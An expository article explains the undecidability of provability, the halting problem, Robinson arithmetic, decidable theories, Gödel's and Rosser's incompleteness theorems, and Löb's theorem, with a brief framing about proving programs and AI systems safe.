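# The undecidability of provability, and what can be proved about programs and AI systems

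## What do "provable" and "undecidable" mean?

A statement is provable in a theory if it follows from the theory's axioms by a finite chain of steps that a machine could check. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can determine for every statement whether such a chain exists. This result is the undecidability of provability. Kurt Gödel had already shown in 1931 that in any consistent theory that includes some basic arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted. Both results cover statements about computer programs, so people cite them when arguing about whether anyone could prove an AI system safe.

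### Theories of numbers

A formal theory consists of an exact language, a set of axioms, and rules of inference for deriving new statements from established ones. An algorithm must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a rule has been used correctly. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, .... Its language has a symbol for 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", signs for addition and multiplication, and logical words such as "not", "if" and "for every". The number 2 is written S(S(0)).

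Robinson arithmetic (Q) is a weak fragment of PA with only seven axioms. Three concern S: 0 is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, and every number except 0 is a successor. The other four are the rules for addition and multiplication: x + 0 = x, x + S(y) = S(x + y), x × 0 = 0, and x × S(y) = (x × y) + x. These axioms are enough to work out any particular sum. For example, the proof of 1 + 1 = 2 is S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)). They are also enough to verify any finished run of any computer program, because each step is arithmetic on the numbers that encode the machine's state.

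Q cannot prove some simple general statements. It proves that 0 is not its own successor, that 1 is not, and so on for each number, but it does not prove that *no* number is its own successor. All seven axioms also hold in a structure that adds to the numbers an object ∞ for which S(∞) = ∞. The general statement is false in that structure, so it cannot follow from the axioms. PA adds induction: if 0 has a property, and S(x) has it whenever x does, then every number has it. Induction proves that no number is its own successor, because 0 is not, and if x is not, then S(x) is not either, since different numbers have different successors. Induction is a template that yields infinitely many axioms, one for each property that the language can express, but a program can easily check whether a given sentence fits the template.

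ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is at the strong end. Mathematicians can construct numbers, functions and spaces in it as sets. It is more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*.

A theory of numbers can also handle statements, proofs and programs, because these are all strings of symbols and a string can be coded as a number, much as a computer stores text as zeros and ones. Gödel introduced such a coding for statements and proofs, and Turing did the same for machines in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). In Turing's scheme, a small machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever has the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317, and anyone can reconstruct the machine from the digits.

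### Checking a proof and searching for one

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the definition of proof that goes back to David Hilbert. A proof is a list of formal statements, the last of which is the theorem. Each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". A program can check a proof by comparing each statement with the axioms and the statements before it. The list is finite, so the program finishes.

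A proof can be quick to check even if it took very long to find. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in the language of the proof-checking system Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independently written checkers had accepted it. One checker took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to check the whole proof, and a second took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026).

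One can search for a proof of a statement mechanically by generating every finite string of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each is a proof of it. If the statement is provable, the search will eventually find a proof. If it is not, the search never ends. However long the search has run without success, it cannot rule out a longer proof. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing a test for being a proof, which theories of this kind have, with a test for being a theorem, which they usually lack.

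A set is *decidable* if one algorithm correctly determines whether any given candidate is a member, and always stops. The set of even numbers is decidable, and so is the set of proofs in PA. A set is *listable* (the technical term is computably enumerable) if an algorithm prints its members one after another, possibly without end. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) gives the example of the set of programs that eventually stop. In round 1 the algorithm gives program 1 a single step, in round 2 it gives programs 1 and 2 two steps each, and so on. After each round it prints the number of every program that has stopped. Every program that stops will appear on the list, but someone waiting for a program that runs forever will never learn from the list that it won't appear. If both a set and its complement are listable, the set is decidable, because an algorithm can run the two listings side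 by side until the candidate appears on one of them.

The theorems of any formal theory are listable by the brute search above. Whether they are also decidable depends on the theory, and three of its properties matter here.

- A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Q is consistent, since its axioms are all true of the whole numbers. One contradiction would ruin a theory completely. As *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) spells out, a proof of A gives a proof of "A or B" for any B whatever, and a proof of "not A" then leaves B.
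- A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. PA is sound, on the ordinary understanding of the whole numbers. Soundness asks for more than consistency: add to Q the axiom "some number is its own successor", and the result is consistent, because the structure with ∞ satisfies it, but it proves a falsehood about the whole numbers.
- A theory is *complete* if it proves or refutes every statement in its language. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is complete.

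If a theory is consistent and complete, we can alternate between searching for a proof of a statement and searching for a proof of its negation. The search must end, because one of the two proofs exists. Presburger arithmetic is decidable for this reason. Q is incomplete, as the successor example shows, so both searches can run forever.

Two kinds of statement matter more than others for programs. A *halting statement* asserts that a given program stops. If it is true, a record of the finished run proves it, and Q can verify the record. A *universal statement* asserts that a checkable condition holds for every whole number, and a single counterexample refutes it. Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is one: every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For any one even number there are finitely many pairs to try. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker relative of the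 conjecture, in which the two summands need only have an odd number of prime factors, but the original was still open, as 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reported. The conjecture is equivalent to the statement that this program never stops:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
stop
```

### Hilbert's decision problem

In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula of logic is valid, meaning true whatever objects and properties its symbols stand for. "Everything is either F or not F" is a valid formula. Their problem was called the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". Gödel soon showed that a formula is valid exactly when it can be proved using the rules of logic, so Church and Turing could treat the problem as one about provability.

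Hilbert and Ackermann regarded the Entscheidungsproblem as the main problem of mathematical logic. A procedure for deciding what is provable by logic alone would also decide what is provable in any theory with finitely many axioms, such as Q, because a statement is provable in such a theory exactly when "if all the axioms hold, then so does this statement" is provable by logic alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* collects reactions from the time. Heinrich Behmann, of Hilbert's group in Göttingen, called the procedure a philosophers' stone that might let one hand over the proving of theorems to "mathematical laborers". G. H. Hardy thought in 1928 that no such system of rules existed, and was glad, since it would put mathematicians out of work. John von Neumann also doubted that one existed, but admitted that he had no idea how to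 prove that it didn't.

Proving that no procedure exists for a task requires a definition of "procedure", whereas one can prove that a procedure exists by producing one that everybody recognises as mechanical. Turing defined a procedure as something that can be carried out by an idealised machine with finitely many internal conditions and a paper tape, which it reads and writes one square at a time. Church arrived at an equivalent definition by another route. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions capture everything one could reasonably call an algorithm. It is not a theorem, since it compares an informal idea with a formal one, but Nesterov knows of no seriously proposed counterexample. Turing also described a universal machine, which takes the code of any other machine and carries out that machine's computation. With these definitions, Turing and Church could show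 that the answer to Hilbert's question is no.

### The halting problem

The best-known undecidable problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. An algorithm that could do this would settle Goldbach's conjecture if applied to the short program above.

Suppose somebody has written a function `halts(p, x)` that always returns True if program p stops on input x and False if p runs forever. Then the following is also a program.

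```
def q(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass    # run for ever
    else:
        return              # stop
```

Suppose q runs with its own text as the input. If `halts(q, q)` returns True, q enters the endless loop, so the answer was wrong. If it returns False, q stops at once, so the answer was wrong again. Hence no such function exists. A program can take its own text as input because that text is a string like any other. A word counter, for example, can count the words in its own source code.

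The argument shows that each proposed `halts` fails on a program built specially from it. It doesn't show that the function is wrong about many other programs, or about any program written for a practical purpose. It also doesn't rule out a function that is allowed to return "don't know".

Crediting this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, as computer scientists usually do, is only roughly right. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur in the paper and that Turing's machines are meant to print digits forever. Turing proved that it is undecidable whether a machine prints infinitely many digits, and then whether it ever prints a given symbol. The second problem is easy to translate into the halting problem and back, so Hamkins and Nenu consider a qualified attribution fair. Stephen Kleene published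 the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Programmers still knew the proof partly as folklore when Strachey (1965) published a version a few lines long in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Turing had once explained the proof to him in a railway carriage, but he had forgotten the details. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, guided a computer program through the proof.

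### Two meanings of "undecidable"

"Undecidable" has two meanings that are often confused. When applied to the halting problem, it describes a *class* of questions for which no single algorithm gives all the right answers. Logicians also use it for a *single statement* that a particular theory neither proves nor refutes. For example, the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is intermediate in size between the whole numbers and the real numbers, is undecidable in ZFC in this second sense, provided that ZFC is consistent. Poonen notes that mathematicians now mostly use "undecidable" for classes of questions, since they can call a single statement "independent" instead.

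A problem can be undecidable in the algorithmic sense only if it contains infinitely many questions. A single yes-or-no question, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, is always decidable. One program prints "yes" and stops, another prints "no" and stops, and one of them gives the right answer. We may not know which, but the definition only requires that a correct algorithm exist. The same goes for whether one particular program halts, and for any finite list of questions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible answer sheets, and a program that prints the correct one exists, as *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) explains in an appendix.

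A statement is always independent of a particular theory. For example, "No number is its own successor" is independent of Q, but PA proves it in three lines. If a theory doesn't prove a statement, we can add the statement as an axiom to get a theory that does, but this gives us no reason to believe the statement.

Poonen shows that if a class of questions is undecidable, any theory that can express the questions and never proves a wrong answer must leave infinitely many of them open. But this follows from the undecidability of the class as a whole, so an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular question is among those left open.

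### Formal verification

Formal verification applies such proofs to software and hardware. Engineers write a specification, which is a formal statement of what a program must do. A sorting program, for example, must return exactly the items it received, in ascending order. The engineers then give a proof in some theory that the program meets the specification. A machine can check the proof line by line, whether a person or another program found it.

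## Why can no algorithm decide what is provable?

No algorithm can always tell whether a statement has a proof, even though a machine can check a finished proof. Let T be any consistent theory that extends Q, which means that T proves everything Q proves. Then no algorithm correctly determines, for every statement, whether T proves it.

Two short proofs show that no algorithm can decide what is provable in T. The easier one turns a decision procedure for T into a solution of the halting problem, but it works only if T is sound. The other involves running a program on its own text and works for every consistent T. The proof assistant Coq checks both proofs in a library hosted by Saarland University.

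### From programs to arithmetic

Both proofs rely on turning statements about programs into statements about numbers. For example, a program might receive a number k and look for a number n such that n × n = n + k.

```
def search(k):
    n = 0
    while n * n != n + k:
        n = n + 1
    stop
```

With k = 2 the program stops at n = 2, because 2 × 2 = 2 + 2. With k = 1 it never stops, because neither 0 nor 1 works, and from 2 onwards n × n is at least n + n, which is more than n + 1. In the language of Q, "search stops on input k" becomes "there is an n such that n × n = n + k".

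Most programs don't reduce to a single equation, so the general translation describes the program's run. One number can encode a machine's entire state at a given moment, so a finite run is a list of such numbers. The halting statement is that some finite list begins with the machine's starting state, follows the program's rules from each entry to the next, and ends in a state where the program stops.

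The language of Q has no lists, but Gödel showed how to pack a list into two numbers, a and r. Entry number i, counting from 0, is the remainder when r is divided by a × (i + 1) + 1. In the run of `search(2)`, for example, n takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The pair a = 2, r = 51 codes this list, since dividing 51 by 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders 0, 1 and 2. A suitable pair exists for every finite list, and addition and multiplication are enough to define remainders.

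### Q proves every true halting statement

If a program stops, Q proves that it stops. *Notes on Undecidability and Incompleteness* (Simpson, 2008) builds up to this from simpler facts. Q proves the correct value of any sum or product of particular numbers. It also proves that any two different numbers are different. To refute 2 = 3, for example, one removes an S from both sides twice, which leaves 0 = 1, contradicting the axiom that 0 is not a successor. Q also proves for each particular number, say 3, that the only numbers up to 3 are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

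With this last fact, Q can verify a claim about every step of a finite run by checking each step in turn. More generally, Q proves or refutes every statement in which "for every" and "there is" range only up to some fixed number. If a program stops, some number codes its run. Q proves that this number does so, and it follows by logic that such a number exists. For `search(2)`, the proof is that 2 × 2 = (2 × 1) + 2 = ((2 × 0) + 2) + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 4, so some n satisfies n × n = n + 2.

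Q also proves no false halting statement, because its axioms are true. So it proves exactly the true ones. Yet Q is too weak to prove that (x + y) + z always equals x + (y + z), as *Finding the limit of incompleteness I* (2019) points out.

Q proves much less about programs that run forever. For example, it doesn't prove that `search(1)` never stops. All seven axioms of Q hold in the earlier structure that adds to the whole numbers an object ∞ with S(∞) = ∞. In that structure, ∞ × ∞ = ∞ and ∞ + 1 = ∞, so n = ∞ solves the equation n × n = n + 1. The axioms therefore can't imply that the equation has no solution.

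### The proof from soundness

Suppose T is a sound theory extending Q, and somebody has written a function `provable(s)` that always stops and returns True if T proves the statement s and False if it does not. We can then write the following program.

```
def halts(p, x):
    s = the arithmetical statement "p stops on input x"
    return provable(s)
```

If p stops on input x, then Q proves s, so T proves s too, and `halts` returns True. If p runs forever, then s is false, and T proves nothing false, so `halts` returns False. `halts` would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so `provable` does not exist. This holds however `provable` was supposed to work, whether by searching for proofs or by some method nobody has thought of yet.

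The argument needs only that T proves no false halting statement, not that T is fully sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this condition 1-consistency. In his main paper of 1936, *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, Church assumed ω-consistency, a somewhat stronger condition that Gödel had introduced. A theory violates ω-consistency if it proves that some number has a property and also proves that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every number.

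A theory can be consistent and still violate both conditions. Let T be Q plus the axiom "`search(1)` stops", which means "there is an n such that n × n = n + 1". T is consistent, since the structure with ∞ satisfies all eight axioms, but the new axiom is false of the whole numbers. If we built `halts` from a function `provable` for T, it would wrongly return True for `search(1)`. A function that gives wrong answers about halting doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, so the proof fails for T.

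Nobody could expose the mistake by computing, either. T proves of each number that it is not a solution, but no finite collection of these facts contradicts the axiom that a solution exists. *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* (Aaronson, 2011) gives a stranger example, a "self-hating theory", which consists of a consistent theory F plus the false axiom that F is inconsistent. The proof from soundness does not rule out that some theory like these is decidable.

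### The proof from consistency

A consistent theory T that includes Q can prove false statements about a program that runs forever, but not about a run that has finished, because Q proves the correct statement about that run. We can avoid this problem by building the contradiction from a program that certainly stops.

Suppose again that `provable` always stops and correctly determines whether T proves a statement. This time we assume only that T is consistent and extends Q. Program D takes the text of a program p as input.

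```
def D(p):
    s = the arithmetical statement "p run on p outputs 0"
    if provable(s):
        return 1
    else:
        return 0
```

D stops on every input because `provable` does. When D runs on its own text, the statement s is "D run on D outputs 0".

- If T proves s, then `provable(s)` returns True and D outputs 1. This is a finished run, so Q proves that D run on D does not output 0. T proves this as well, so T proves both s and its negation, and T is inconsistent.
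- If T does not prove s, then `provable(s)` returns False and D outputs 0. This is also a finished run, so Q proves that D run on D outputs 0. That is s, so T proves s after all.

Both cases contradict the assumptions, so there is no such function as `provable`.

The case where D outputs 1 needs more care. Q can verify the run that ends in 1, but it must also rule out a second run that ends in 0 and whose code is some object like ∞. A real program has only one run on a given input, but the obvious general proof of this uses induction, which Q lacks. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 trick avoids this problem by rewording s as "some number y codes a finished run of p on p with output 0, and no number up to y codes a finished run of p on p with any other output". The second half doesn't affect whether s is true.

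Suppose the number N codes the run that ends in 1. Q proves that every y is either at most N or at least N. If y is at most N, it is one of 0, 1, ..., N, and Q proves for each of these that it does not code a run with output 0. If y is at least N, then N is a number up to y that codes a run with a different output, which violates the second half of s. So Q refutes s.

D is an instance of Cantor's diagonal argument. Suppose an infinite table has a row for each formula with one blank, a column for each number, and a "yes" wherever T proves the formula with that number filled in. If T were decidable, a program could compute any entry. Every decidable property of numbers would also have a row, because T proves the corresponding formula when a number has the property and refutes it when the number doesn't. But reversing the entries on the diagonal would give a decidable property that differs from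 every row, so T can't be decidable. The Open Logic Project's *Consistent Extensions of Q are Undecidable* bases its proof on the lemma that no computable table has a row for every decidable property.

Aaronson found a closely related proof while looking for one to teach to computer scientists. He defines the *consistent guessing problem*, in which the input is a program that may accept, reject or run forever. A solver must always stop. It must answer correctly if the program accepts or rejects, and it may give either answer if the program runs forever. A program like D shows that no algorithm can do this. A reader then told Aaronson that Stephen Kleene's 1967 textbook had basically the same argument.

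*The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* (Taylor, 2024) explains that no program could solve the halting problem by consulting an arbitrary correct guesser. So the proof from consistency excludes more than the proof from soundness does, including any machine that is allowed to be wrong about every program that runs forever.

### Adding axioms does not help

Logicians call a theory *essentially undecidable* if every consistent extension of it is undecidable. The proof from consistency shows that Q has this property. Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson published the result in 1953, in the book that introduced Q. They chose the letter Q because it follows P, their name for Peano Arithmetic, according to *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015).

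PA is therefore undecidable, and so is PA with any further axioms that don't produce a contradiction. ZFC is about sets, so it doesn't literally contain Q, but if we define the whole numbers as certain sets, ZFC proves the translated axioms of Q. The arithmetical statements whose translations ZFC proves form a theory that extends Q. If ZFC is consistent, so is this theory, and a decision procedure for ZFC would decide it, which is impossible. Consistency is essential because every statement is provable in an inconsistent theory, so a program that always answers "yes" would correctly decide what is provable.

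*Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) reports that if we delete any one of the seven axioms of Robinson's Q, the remaining six have an extension that is both complete and decidable. For example, without the axiom that 0 is not a successor, the other six hold in a world whose only number is 0, with S(0) = 0. A program can decide whether any given statement is true in that world, because it has only one object to check.

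Provability in ZFC is no harder to decide than provability in Q, even though ZFC proves much more. Marian Pour-El and Saul Kripke showed that provability is equally hard to decide in all consistent theories that have listable theorems and include Q, directly or in translation. An algorithm can translate statements of ZFC into statements of Q so that theorems become theorems and non-theorems become non-theorems. A decision procedure for Q would therefore decide ZFC as well.

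### Pure logic is undecidable too

The undecidability of Q also settles Hilbert's decision problem, which concerns first-order logic, the logic of "not", "if", "for every" and "there is" that needs no axioms about numbers. An algorithm that decided what is provable in this logic would also decide what is provable in Q, because the seven axioms of Q fit into the "if" part of a single statement. No algorithm decides Q, so none decides first-order logic. This argument would not work with PA, because its infinitely many axioms cannot fit into a single statement.

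The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this route to Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson. Church and Turing did not have Q in 1936. Church used the lambda calculus, a formalism he had devised in which one computes by rewriting expressions. Some expressions eventually reach a normal form, where nothing is left to rewrite, while others never do. He proved that no algorithm can tell which expressions have a normal form.

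Church (1936) carried the result over to logic in a two-page sequel, *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*. He took the finitely many equations that define a function listing all the rewritings of an expression and added them to logic as axioms. He then moved them into the "if" part of an implication, as we did with the axioms of Q. He also noted that the problem remains undecidable even for formulas that begin with three uses of "there is" followed by any number of uses of "for every".

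Turing translated a question about machines directly into logic. For each machine, he wrote an implication whose "if" part describes the machine's rules and starting position and whose "then" part is the statement that the machine prints a 0 at some point. This implication is provable exactly when the machine does print a 0. An algorithm for deciding provability could therefore determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which Turing had already shown no algorithm can do.

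First-order logic is undecidable, but not essentially undecidable. If we add axioms describing the world whose only number is 0, we get a decidable theory.

### Incompleteness as a by-product

If a theory is both consistent and complete, we can decide whether a sentence is provable in it by searching for a proof and a refutation of the sentence side by side. But no consistent theory that extends Q is decidable, so every such theory is incomplete. This is Rosser's stronger form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and the argument doesn't use Gödel's self-referential sentence. The proof from soundness shows only that T can't be both sound and complete.

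The argument assumes that an algorithm can recognise the axioms of T, since otherwise we couldn't search for proofs. Without this assumption, the theory whose axioms are all the true statements about the whole numbers would be a counterexample. It is consistent and complete, and it extends Q. It is undecidable for the same reason as the others, so no algorithm can list all the truths of arithmetic.

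The argument so far doesn't show what kind of statement T leaves open. Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, shows this using another attempt to solve the halting problem. Given a program and an input, the procedure runs the program while searching for a proof in T that it never stops, and reports whichever result comes first.

If T is consistent, every report is correct. When a program stops, Q proves that it stops, and hence so does T, so T can't also prove that it never stops. Since the halting problem is undecidable, the procedure must sometimes report nothing, which can happen only if a program runs forever and T doesn't prove that it does. So for every consistent T with recognisable axioms, there is a program that never stops although T cannot prove it. For Q, `search(1)` is such a program. PA proves that `search(1)` never stops, but there are other programs that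 never stop although PA cannot prove it.

Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson also proved that every consistent decidable theory has a consistent extension that is both complete and decidable. To build it, we go through all the statements of the theory's language in a fixed order and add each one as an axiom unless it contradicts the theory together with the earlier additions. We can check this with the decision procedure, because a new statement causes a contradiction exactly when the theory proves "if the earlier additions hold, then this statement does not". The extension is decidable because we can find out whether it contains statement number 500 by carrying out the first 500 steps. It follows, as *Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (2022) notes, that a theory is essentially undecidable exactly when it is essentially incomplete, meaning that none of its consistent extensions with recognisable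 axioms is complete.

### What an algorithm can list

From here on, let T be a consistent extension of Q whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. The theorems of T are listable, and so are the statements T refutes, because these are the statements whose negations are theorems.

No algorithm can list the statements that T does *not* prove. Otherwise the theorems and the non-theorems would both be listable, and T would be decidable. Church used the same argument in 1936 to show that the expressions without a normal form are not listable, and credited the observation to Rosser.

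The independent statements are not listable either. Every statement is a theorem of T, refutable in T, or independent of T. If an algorithm could list the independent statements, we could generate all three lists side by side. Any given statement would appear on exactly one of them after a finite time, and we would know whether T proves it.

A proof is a machine-checkable certificate that a statement is provable. No kind of machine-checkable certificate covers every unprovable statement. If one did, an algorithm could generate every string of symbols, pick out the valid certificates, and so list the non-theorems, which no algorithm can do. Many individual statements can still be convincingly shown to be independent. For example, the structure with ∞ shows that Q doesn't refute "`search(1)` stops", and Q doesn't prove this statement either, because it is false and Q is sound. But no collection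 of such methods that an algorithm could apply will show the independence of every independent statement.

Undecidability does not imply that, for some particular statement, it is impossible to find out whether T proves it. Church made the corresponding point about normal forms. Suppose somebody showed that no method could ever settle whether T proves a statement s. If T did prove s, the brute search would eventually find the proof and settle the question. It would follow that T does not prove s, which also settles the question and contradicts the supposition.

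### Theories that are decidable

Some substantial theories do have decision procedures. Mojżesz Presburger found one in 1929 for the whole numbers with addition only, and Thoralf Skolem found one in 1930 for the positive whole numbers with multiplication only. In 1948 Tarski published one for the real numbers with both addition and multiplication, and showed that elementary Euclidean geometry is also decidable.

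None of these contradicts the theorem, because none of the languages can describe the runs of arbitrary programs. Gödel's method of encoding a list as two numbers uses both addition and multiplication, and it works only with whole numbers.

Presburger arithmetic can express "n is even" as "there is an m such that m + m = n". But any set of numbers it can define is periodic from some point on, as the even numbers are. `search` stops on inputs 0, 2, 6, 12, 20 and so on, with ever larger gaps, so no formula of Presburger arithmetic defines this set. Skolem's theory has multiplication but not addition. If we swap the primes 2 and 3 in the factorisation of every number, all the facts about multiplication remain true. A formula about multiplication alone therefore can't distinguish 2 from 3 or express "the next number after n".

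Tarski's theory has both operations, and its language can express the statement "there is an x such that x × x = x + 1". As a statement about real numbers it is true, because x = (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618, is a solution. But `search(1)` tries only whole numbers, so the statement no longer expresses that the program stops. To express that, we would need a formula meaning "x is a whole number". Tarski's language has no such formula, because the only sets of real numbers it can define are those made up of finitely many points and intervals.

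Tarski's procedure removes the phrases "there is" and "for every". For example, by the quadratic formula, "there is an x such that x × x = x + k" holds for a real number k exactly when 4k + 1 is at least 0. The second condition doesn't mention x, so we can check it by calculation. Tarski found a way to do this for every statement in the language, however many of these phrases it contains.

A theory can prove a great deal and still be decidable. Tarski's theory proves or disproves every statement in its language, including those of elementary Euclidean geometry. Q cannot even prove that 0 + x = x for every x, but it is undecidable because it can describe the run of any program and verify any run that finishes.

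## What can a theory not prove about itself?

Searching for a proof is a computation, so a theory that can describe the runs of programs can also describe its own proofs and express the claim that it is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory with a modest amount of induction cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which is more general, shows that such a theory proves "if this theory proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ.

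### The provability predicate

T is still a consistent extension of Q whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. A program can check whether the number x codes a proof in T of the statement with code y. There is therefore an arithmetical formula Proof(x, y) for this relation, and Q correctly proves or refutes it for any two particular numbers. The *provability predicate* is the formula "there is an x such that Proof(x, y)". We write □φ for this formula with the code of φ in place of y, so □φ expresses "T proves φ" in arithmetic.

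□φ is a halting statement, because it means that the brute search for a proof of φ stops. If T proves φ, then □φ is true, so Q proves □φ, and so does T. If T does not prove φ, then □φ is false, but T may be unable to refute it, just as T cannot always prove that a program runs forever.

A theory is inconsistent exactly when it proves 0 = 1, since a contradiction makes everything provable. The consistency statement Con(T) is therefore "not □(0 = 1)". This is the universal statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1.

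### The diagonal lemma

In the last section, program D ran on its own text. The counterpart for sentences is the *diagonal lemma*. For every formula A(x) with one blank, there is a sentence D such that T proves "D if and only if A(the code of D)".

To construct D, let sub(n) be the code of the sentence you get by writing the number n into the blank of formula number n. A program can compute sub. Let B(x) be the formula A(sub(x)), let b be its code, and let D be B(b), which is the sentence A(sub(b)). Since formula number b is B(x), sub(b) is the code of B(b), which is D. The computation of sub(b) finishes, so T proves that sub(b) is the code of D, and the equivalence follows.

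Gödel proved only the case he needed, and Rudolf Carnap apparently found the general lemma in 1934. The lemma shows only that D and A(the code of D) have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking literally the common description of D as a sentence that says of itself that it has property A.

### Gödel's sentence and Rosser's

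If A is "T does not prove the statement with this code", the lemma gives Gödel's sentence G, and T proves "G if and only if not □G".

- T does not prove G. If it did, □G would be a true halting statement, so T would prove □G. By the equivalence, T would then also prove "not G", and T would be inconsistent.
- T does not refute G, provided that T proves no false halting statements. If T proved "not G", it would prove □G by the equivalence. But T does not prove G, so □G is false.

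G is therefore true: Q already proves the equivalence, and T does not in fact prove G.

Consistency alone is not enough for the second half. The "self-hating" theory, PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", is consistent, as the second incompleteness theorem will show. But it proves its own inconsistency, so it proves □φ for every φ, including □G for its own Gödel sentence G. It therefore refutes G.

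A statement φ is *Rosser-provable* in T if some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of "not φ". If T is consistent, the Rosser-provable statements are exactly the provable ones. Rosser's sentence for T is a sentence R for which T proves "R if and only if R is not Rosser-provable". If T is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes R.

- Suppose T proves R, and N is the code of the proof. Since T is consistent, no number below N codes a proof of "not R". Q can check this, so T proves that R is Rosser-provable. Hence T proves "not R", a contradiction.
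- Suppose T proves "not R", and M is the code of the proof. Since T is consistent, none of the numbers 0, 1, ..., M codes a proof of R, and Q can check this too. Any larger code of a proof of R would come after M, which codes a proof of "not R". So T proves that R is not Rosser-provable. Hence T proves R, again a contradiction.

### The second incompleteness theorem

The next step is to carry out the first half of Gödel's argument inside T. This works if the provability predicate satisfies three conditions, where → means "if ... then":

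1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

We have already seen that the first condition holds. The second states that joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as a last line gives a proof of ψ. The third states that T itself proves the first. This requires T to prove a general fact about all finished computations, which takes induction. PA satisfies all three conditions, but Grobner (2026) points out in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* that the third can fail for Q. Martin Löb published this list in 1955. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used a clumsier one in 1939, in the first detailed proof of the second incompleteness theorem.

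Suppose □G. Then □□G, by condition 3. T also proves G → not □G, so □G implies □(not □G), by conditions 1 and 2. Thus if T proved G, it would prove both □G and "not □G", and so it would prove 0 = 1. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves □G → not Con(T). The contrapositive is Con(T) → not □G, and "not □G" is equivalent to G, so T proves Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G. We know that T does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(T).

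A proof of Con(T) in T would not reassure anyone who doubted T, since an inconsistent T would prove Con(T) too. The theorem matters more because it also rules out proofs of Con(T) in weaker theories. If some part of T proved Con(T), T would prove it too. Hilbert had hoped to prove powerful theories consistent by elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, and this hope fails if T can formalise all such reasoning.

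A different theory can still prove that T is consistent. For example, ZFC proves that PA is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen also proved this in 1936, using induction along an ordering longer than that of the whole numbers, a principle that PA cannot prove.

The theorem also depends on how we express consistency. T proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable. Let M code a proof of "not 0 = 1". T proves that no number up to M codes a proof of 0 = 1, and any larger proof does not count because M comes before it. Grobner gives a cruder example, redefining "provable" as "provable and different from 0 = 1". Neither definition satisfies all three conditions, so the argument above does not apply to either.

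### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, meaning that T proves "H if and only if □H". Unlike G, which leads to a contradiction if T proves it, H leads to no obvious contradiction whether or not T proves it. Löb showed that T proves every such H. His paper also contains a more general result, which he credited to an anonymous referee who was in fact Henkin.

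The general result, now called Löb's theorem, is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses a sentence ψ for which T proves "ψ if and only if (□ψ → φ)". The diagonal lemma supplies ψ. T then proves each of the following:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 1 by condition 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 2 by condition 2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 3 by condition 2.
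5. □ψ → □□ψ, by condition 3.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. □ψ → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. ψ, from line 8 by the choice of ψ.
10. □ψ, from line 9 by condition 1.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

Henkin's question is now easy. T proves □H → H, so it proves H.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is 0 = 1. Since T proves "not 0 = 1", the implication □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to "not □(0 = 1)", which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), it proves 0 = 1.

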